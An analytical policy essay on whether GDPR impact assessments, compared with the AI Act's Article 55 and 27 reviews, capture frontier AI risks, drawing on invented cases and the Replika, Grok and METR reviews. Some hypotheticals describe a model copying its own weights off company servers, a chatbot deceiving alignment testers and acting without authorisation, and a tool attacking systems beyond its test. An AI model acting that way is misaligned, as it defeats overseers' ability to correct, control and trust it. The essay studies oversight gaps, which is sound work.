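Filtering alone is unlikely to remove all personal data from a developer's training set. The K2 Team labelled 7.75 billion web documents for quality and topic. If one in ten of them contained personal data and a filter caught 99.9% of those, about 775,000 would remain. The GDPR has no minimum quantity of personal data.

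Anonymising the finished model works better, although the GDPR still covers the training. If a company proves that a model excellent at finding software flaws is anonymous, it could run the model on its own code all day with very little of the work under the GDPR.

A company developing a general chatbot has little incentive to do any of this just to avoid a review. An impact assessment takes some staff time, whereas Google's experiment with differential privacy produced a model about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The company might well remove personal data for other reasons, such as avoiding fines and complaints, but it would be unlikely to remove all of it.

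The incentive is stronger for a narrow tool. The company in Case B has little use for facts about people, so it loses less by training only on code and mathematics. It might also stop recording which employee uses the tool, which would remove the other reason for an assessment. This would reduce safety, because the company would rely on those logs to notice an employee using the tool to prepare an attack. The GDPR doesn't require the company to delete the logs, and security is a good reason to keep them. But a manager who wants to avoid the paperwork could, with some justification, present deleting them as a privacy improvement.

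A foreign developer's simpler option is not to offer the model in the EU. A company that wants European customers would lose revenue this way, but one that only uses the model internally would not.

### Whether web pretraining makes the trigger nearly universal

Someone could object that these ways of avoiding the trigger hardly matter, because almost every frontier model starts with a web crawl. The trigger would then apply to nearly all of them at least once, and a project like Case B trained from scratch would be a rare exception.

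The evidence from pretraining supports this. The K2 Team used small experiments to predict which data mixture would work best in larger models. Mathematics helped small models quickly but then stopped adding much, while web text became more valuable as models grew. The team predicted that the mixture that did best at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three at 32 billion. The predicted difference was only about two points, but it led the team to choose a mixture with a lot of web text.

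Other work also suggests that developers who are running out of human text are unlikely to give up the text they already have. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a shortage of good human text as the new limit on frontier pretraining, and uses synthetic data to help models learn more from existing text. *It's All Training* notes that one of Microsoft's early Phi models learned mostly from synthetic textbooks, and that later versions brought back selected web data.

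But a trigger that applies to almost everything does little to help an official choose what to examine. Suppose all 20 dangerous projects in the invented country involved personal data. The official would catch them all, but would still have to examine 400 projects for each dangerous one. The EU's AI Act instead uses a threshold for training compute, which at least separates a frontier model from a hospital's classifier.

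The reply is also weaker for later training. On the EDPB's view, if a base model retains personal data, the GDPR technically covers every later stage of training. In practice, the developer would probably rely on the assessment it wrote before the crawl. It has to review that assessment when the risk from the *processing of personal data* changes, and a month of training on programming exercises may not change that risk. A jump like the one from 33.3% to 90.5% on Moonshot's hacking test could therefore happen without a new assessment.

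Whether the trigger catches an internal model depends mostly on where the developer is. A developer in the EU that keeps a web-trained model for its own staff is still covered by the GDPR, because the training data, the usage logs and probably the weights contain personal data. An American lab with a Dublin office could argue that its internal research has no link to what the Dublin office does, at least until the research goes into a product. The lab could probably use an internal model for a year to help build the next one before the GDPR applied to any of that work.

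## Whether the review examines misuse, accidents and loss of control

Suppose the trigger has applied to Case A and the company is writing its impact assessment before the crawl. The invented extract for the chatbot had rows for a leaked phone number, a false accusation, a child's diagnosis and stolen conversations, but none for a user who wants help making a pathogen. Whether the company has to add that row depends on what the phrase "rights and freedoms of natural persons" in Article 35 covers, and on what has to cause the harm.

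### The case for a wide review

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists the right to life (Article 2) and the right to physical and mental integrity (Article 3) ahead of privacy (Article 7) and data protection (Article 8). An epidemic that kills people harms their rights at least as seriously as a leak of their phone numbers. Under Article 1 of the GDPR, the regulation protects people's fundamental rights "and in particular" their right to data protection, which suggests that other rights count too.

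Recital 75 of the GDPR includes physical damage among the harms that processing personal data can cause, and the EDPB repeats this in paragraph 88 of Opinion 28/2024. In paragraph 80, the EDPB discusses the rights that AI models can affect. A model that recommends unsuitable content to vulnerable people may harm their mental health, and one that pre-selects job applicants may affect their right to work. The EDPB also mentions risks to a person's security and safety, for example where somebody uses a model "with malicious intent".

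Paragraph 90, which is more practical, allows authorities to consider whether a developer has taken measures against misuse of its model. For generative AI, the Board's examples are controls that limit deepfakes, disinformation, phishing and other fraud, and manipulative AI agents. A developer can't do much about phishing by cleaning its training data, so it has to find out what the finished model will do for a dishonest user. That is much closer to a safety test than to a privacy notice. These are only examples, so an authority could also consider measures against cyberattacks.

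### The case for a narrow one

Article 35(1) of the GDPR applies where *processing* is likely to result in a high risk. The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, so the risk has to come from that processing, not from the company's product in general.

The wording is also narrower for the assessment's content than for its trigger. The trigger in Article 35(1) refers to natural persons, but Article 35(7)(c), which governs the risk section, refers to the rights and freedoms of "data subjects". Point (d), on safeguards, mentions data subjects "and other persons concerned". The difference may mean little, since point (c) also refers back to the first paragraph, and laws negotiated by hundreds of people are seldom consistent in every phrase. Still, a company that wants a short assessment could reasonably argue that it need only cover risks to data subjects. WP248, the regulators' 2017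 guidance, takes a middle position, in which "rights and freedoms" mainly concerns privacy and data protection but may extend to other rights, such as free speech and freedom from discrimination.

Paragraphs 80 and 90 support a wide review less than they appear to. Both are part of the Board's discussion of the legitimate-interest test, and the Board expressly left impact assessments out of the Opinion. A company that relied on consent or a contract would not have to do the balancing that test requires. The balancing also protects only data subjects, so it leaves out victims whose data is neither in the training set nor processed by the model in use.

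With a web-scale corpus, the company can argue more convincingly that copying the victims' data didn't cause their injuries than that the victims aren't data subjects, because a large part of the population is probably in the corpus. For example, a woman who catches a disease may well have written a forum post that the company copied, but the copying didn't make her ill.

### A model that helps someone make a pathogen

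Suppose a user with some laboratory training asks the chatbot why a step in growing a dangerous virus keeps failing. The chatbot explains the mistake, the user succeeds, and people die.

On the wide reading, the company processed personal data when it trained the model and again when it handled the user's messages. The model's answer to those messages contributed to the deaths, which count as physical damage. The company should therefore have estimated the likelihood and severity of this outcome in advance, had biologists test the model, and described its safeguards.

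One test of this reasoning is whether the harm would still have happened without the personal data. If the company had removed every name from its corpus and the user had written anonymously, the chatbot would have given the same answer, so the personal data contributed nothing to the harm. But if a man used the chatbot to find his former wife's new address and then attacked her, he couldn't have found her without the personal data. Both harms are physical, but only the attack clearly results from the processing of personal data.

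The GDPR doesn't contain this test, and the Board may have a looser connection in mind, since a chatbot that spreads false claims about vaccines would often fail it too. But some limit is necessary, or a chemical plant that keeps staff records would have to cover explosions in its privacy assessment. A defender of the wide reading can reply that the staff records don't run the plant, while the chatbot does its damage by answering the user's messages. That difference makes the pathogen harder to exclude than the explosion, but the danger still comes from the model's information about viruses. The narrow reading is more convincing here. An authority would probably struggle to defend a fine against a company that left the pathogen out, though the company could still choose to include it.

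An authority that adopted the wide reading would still have to judge the company's assessment. It would need people who know which laboratory steps are hard, and probably access to a version of the model without its safeguards. The observations on AI in the Data Protection Commission's supervision report have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for misuse or loss of control. This is evidence of what the Irish regulator focuses on, but it doesn't prove what its staff could do, and a regulator can borrow experts from a government AI institute. The controller writes the assessment before anyone checks it, and a large developer may already employ biologists. A shortage of expertise at the authority therefore weakens the check on the assessment more than the assessment itself.

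Privacy safeguards can also make misuse harder to investigate. The company in Case A planned to delete users' conversations after 30 days, which reduces the harm an intruder could do. But if the police linked an outbreak to the chatbot three months later, the conversation would be gone. Reviewers who considered only privacy would see no drawback to the deletion.

### Accidents and loss of control

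The assessment covers an accident when it affects personal data or affects a person through their data. If an email agent sends a patient's test results to her employer, the company has disclosed health data without authority, which the standard template covers. The hospital in Case C is an even clearer example, and including it does not require a broad reading of the assessment's scope. If the hospital's classifier puts a seriously ill patient in the wrong category and she waits too long for treatment, she suffers physical harm because the hospital processed her record badly.

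If an agent deletes a water company's control software, customers may lose their supply, but the deleted files needn't contain information about anyone. Whether the assessment covers this kind of mistake would therefore depend on whether the files involved contain personal data.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. Suppose a model copied its own weights to a server outside the company. If the weights contained personal data, as the EDPB says they may, this could count as a personal data breach, and the company might have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. The authority would ask whose data was exposed and how to inform them, as it would if a customer database were stolen. The people handling the incident would have more urgent questions, such as whether the copy was running.

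### Replika and its younger users

The best evidence that data protection can deal with safety harms is a case about Replika, a chatbot run by the American company Luka that plays a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The emergency order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), relied on press tests that had found risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Replika gave children sexually inappropriate replies and didn't block users who said they were under age. The Garante also thought that a product designed to affect people's moods could increase the risk to vulnerable users.

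To act on these complaints about a model's behaviour, the Garante had to express them as breaches of data protection law, which it did in its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka maintained that Replika was only for adults, so by letting children register it collected more data than its purpose required. This broke the principle of data minimisation. Luka had also failed to build suitable protection into the service, which Articles 24 and 25 of the GDPR require. To show how serious this was, the Garante cited documented cases of self-harm associated with the chatbot and the sensitive nature of the conversations.

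The Garante found that Luka had not assessed in advance the risks to minors who used the service. This finding nearly describes a breach of Article 35, but the Garante did not find that Luka had infringed that article. The 2025 decision cites it once, in a list of provisions that give effect to the principle of transparency, and the 2023 order doesn't cite it. Luka had submitted an undated, unsigned impact assessment. As in the ChatGPT case, the Garante examined the document mainly for evidence that the company had chosen a legal basis in time.

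The Garante fined Luka €5 million, according to its press release of May 2025, and an appeal was pending at that time. The remedies focused on age. For example, the Garante found that a child the service had turned away could get in by using private browsing and another email address, and it ordered Luka to fix such gaps. A better age check protects children, but it does not keep out suicidal adults.

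One earlier condition did concern the chatbot's answers to everyone. In June 2023 the Garante required Luka to plan a way for users to report inappropriate replies, so that Replika would not repeat them. Luka built the feature, but the Garante couldn't establish what happened after a user reported something. Luka also said it had filters for subjects such as self-harm and murder, which made the chatbot change the subject or suggest sources of help. The Garante published no finding on how well these filters worked, which a safety review would have examined first.

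The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model. According to the press release, the Garante asked about risk assessments and measures to protect data during development, so this investigation may be less relevant to the self-harm cases than the first.

### Grok's sexualised images

The Irish inquiry into Grok cites Article 35 of the GDPR. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to undress them. Many of the victims were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. On 17 February 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had complied with Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35. It had announced no decision by early December.

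The inquiry doesn't depend on a wide reading of "rights and freedoms", because the harm results from the processing of personal data in the strictest sense. A photograph of a recognisable woman is her personal data, and so is a false image of her, which nobody could have made without the photograph. A pathogen isn't connected to anyone's data in this way.

Even so, a decision could help people who care about misuse. X's users chose to make the images, so the DPC may have to decide how far a company must anticipate what its customers will do with a new feature. If it finds that X's assessment should have covered this misuse, other developers will have to consider such misuse before launch, at least where it involves information about real people. That would give them a reason to hire testers who try to abuse a product, and those testers might also find other dangers.

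The DPC learned of the problem from the media, after the images had spread. RTÉ reported that the European Commission had already opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act in January. Vergnolle argues that the act's duty to manage systemic risks should have helped to prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. A new EU ban on AI tools for "nudification" took effect in the first week of December 2026. An advantage of the ban is that nobody has to determine whether the harm comes from processing personal data.

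The DPC needed only a request to get the same company to act on a matter closer to the regulator's usual work. X confirmed in November that it had stopped training models on information its AI agent had gathered about other people, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

### The AI Act's two reviews

The EU's AI Act contains a review designed for the most capable models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

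A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the chatbot in Case A has 200 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens, its training takes about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations,

which is over the threshold. If the hospital's classifier has a million parameters and goes through its 40,000 records fifty times, the same rule gives about 1.2 × 10^13, or roughly 800 billion times too few.

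Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. Recital 110 lists biological weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves among the risks, so the pathogen that barely fits into a GDPR assessment is a standard subject under Article 55. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

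Compute is only a rough indicator of danger. A small model trained intensively on hacking could stay below 10^25 operations and still be better at hacking than a much larger chatbot. The duties are also designed around models that a company puts on the market. Under recital 97, they don't apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and people's rights aren't affected.

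The act's other review, the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, is for organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems. These organisations include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before deployment, the organisation must describe how it will use the system, who could be harmed, how people will supervise it and what will happen if something goes wrong. This requirement applies whether or not the system handles personal data.

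The European Commission published a draft template for this assessment on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Its AI Office drafted the questions with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and was looking for organisations to try them on their own systems. From 2 December 2027, organisations will have to do the assessment and report the results to a market surveillance authority, whereas a GDPR assessment usually stays in the controller's files.

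### Which review would catch what

The table assumes that Case A's model is over the compute threshold, and that Case C is a public hospital that uses its classifier to sort emergency patients, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use. It shows the position under Article 27 from December 2027.

| Hazard | GDPR impact assessment | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** the chatbot gives out a private person's phone number | Yes | Unlikely | No |
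| **A:** it helps a user make a pathogen | Probably not | Yes | No |
| **A:** a fraudster uses it to write phishing emails | Probably | Possibly, if the scale is large | No |
| **A:** it encourages a distressed user to self-harm | Probably | Possibly | No |
| **B:** an employee uses the tool to attack a power company | Probably not | Doubtful | No |
| **B:** a thief steals the weights | Only as a leak of personal data | Doubtful | No |
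| **B:** the tool attacks a system outside its assigned test | Probably not | Doubtful | No |
| **C:** a wrong category delays a patient's treatment | Yes | No | Yes |
| **C:** the classifier is less accurate for one ethnic group | Yes | No | Yes |

The hospital gets two overlapping reviews, and both would consider the delayed patient. Article 27 allows the hospital to build on its GDPR assessment, so the second review should be less work than the first.

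Misuse, accidents and loss of control are least likely to be reviewed in Case B, although it is the project most likely to help somebody attack a power company. The developer of the base model may well have assessed it under Article 55, but that assessment would cover the model before the company in Case B trained it further to find software flaws. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and this company could stay far below that. Even if it exceeded the limit, it could argue that the tool is purely internal. That argument would be weaker if the company used the tool to secure software that it sells. It would also be hard to claim that people's rights are unaffected if misuse of the tool could cut off their electricity. "Doubtful" is therefore a fairer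 answer than "no", but nobody should rely on such a review taking place.

### Reviews that look at how a model behaves

Reviews outside data protection law can directly examine a model's behaviour. Suppose the company in Case A has trained its chatbot and runs alignment tests, which check whether the chatbot behaves as the company intends. The chatbot deceives the testers and does things they haven't authorised, so the company cancels the launch.

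A GDPR assessment could hardly have found this deception, because the company wrote its assessment before the crawl, when there was no model to test. Such deception can be found only by running the finished model and comparing its reports with its actions. The company must review the assessment later if the risk from its processing changes, but a model that exceeds its instructions may be using the same personal data as one that follows them.

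Tests like these can stop a release before anyone outside the company uses the model. But the company sets the standard, runs the tests and decides what to do about the results. If the chatbot failed and the company launched it anyway, outsiders might never learn about the failure.

The AI developer Anthropic has published its reasoning about such dangers and let an outside group examine some of it. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company's 186-page risk report of August 2026 covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A GDPR assessment is most likely to leave out these subjects. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

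Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of that report. METR could therefore check whether the redacted parts changed the conclusion, while someone who reads only a redacted report has to trust that they don't. METR also promised to publish an updated review if Anthropic changed the public version in ways that materially affected METR's opinions.

METR knows what to look for in a model, but it can't fine Anthropic, demand documents from it or stop a release, and it sees only what the company agrees to show. As a data protection authority, the DPC can demand an impact assessment and go to court, but the assessment will mostly be about data. Article 55 comes closest to combining legal powers with scrutiny of the model itself, since the Commission can request information from a provider, evaluate the model and impose fines.

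### Fourteen weeks and four models

Prior consultation under the GDPR can take fourteen weeks, not counting pauses. On 18 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. At that rate, Google would release about eight models during a fourteen-week consultation.

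Under the GDPR, one assessment can cover a set of similar processing operations, so a company wouldn't need a new consultation for each model if it trained them all on much the same data and offered them in the same way. This is sensible for privacy, because a later model probably poses about the same risk to people in the training data as the first. It is unsuitable for frontier risk, because two models can share a corpus, a privacy notice and a legal basis but differ greatly in how well they break into networks.

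An external review can take less than fourteen weeks. METR published its review of the sabotage report on 12 March 2026, 29 days after the date on the version it reviewed. By then it had also received a revised version from Anthropic. Anthropic cooperated with the review, and METR was checking the company's written argument, not testing a model from scratch. At the pace Google released models in the autumn, two more would still have come out before the review was published.
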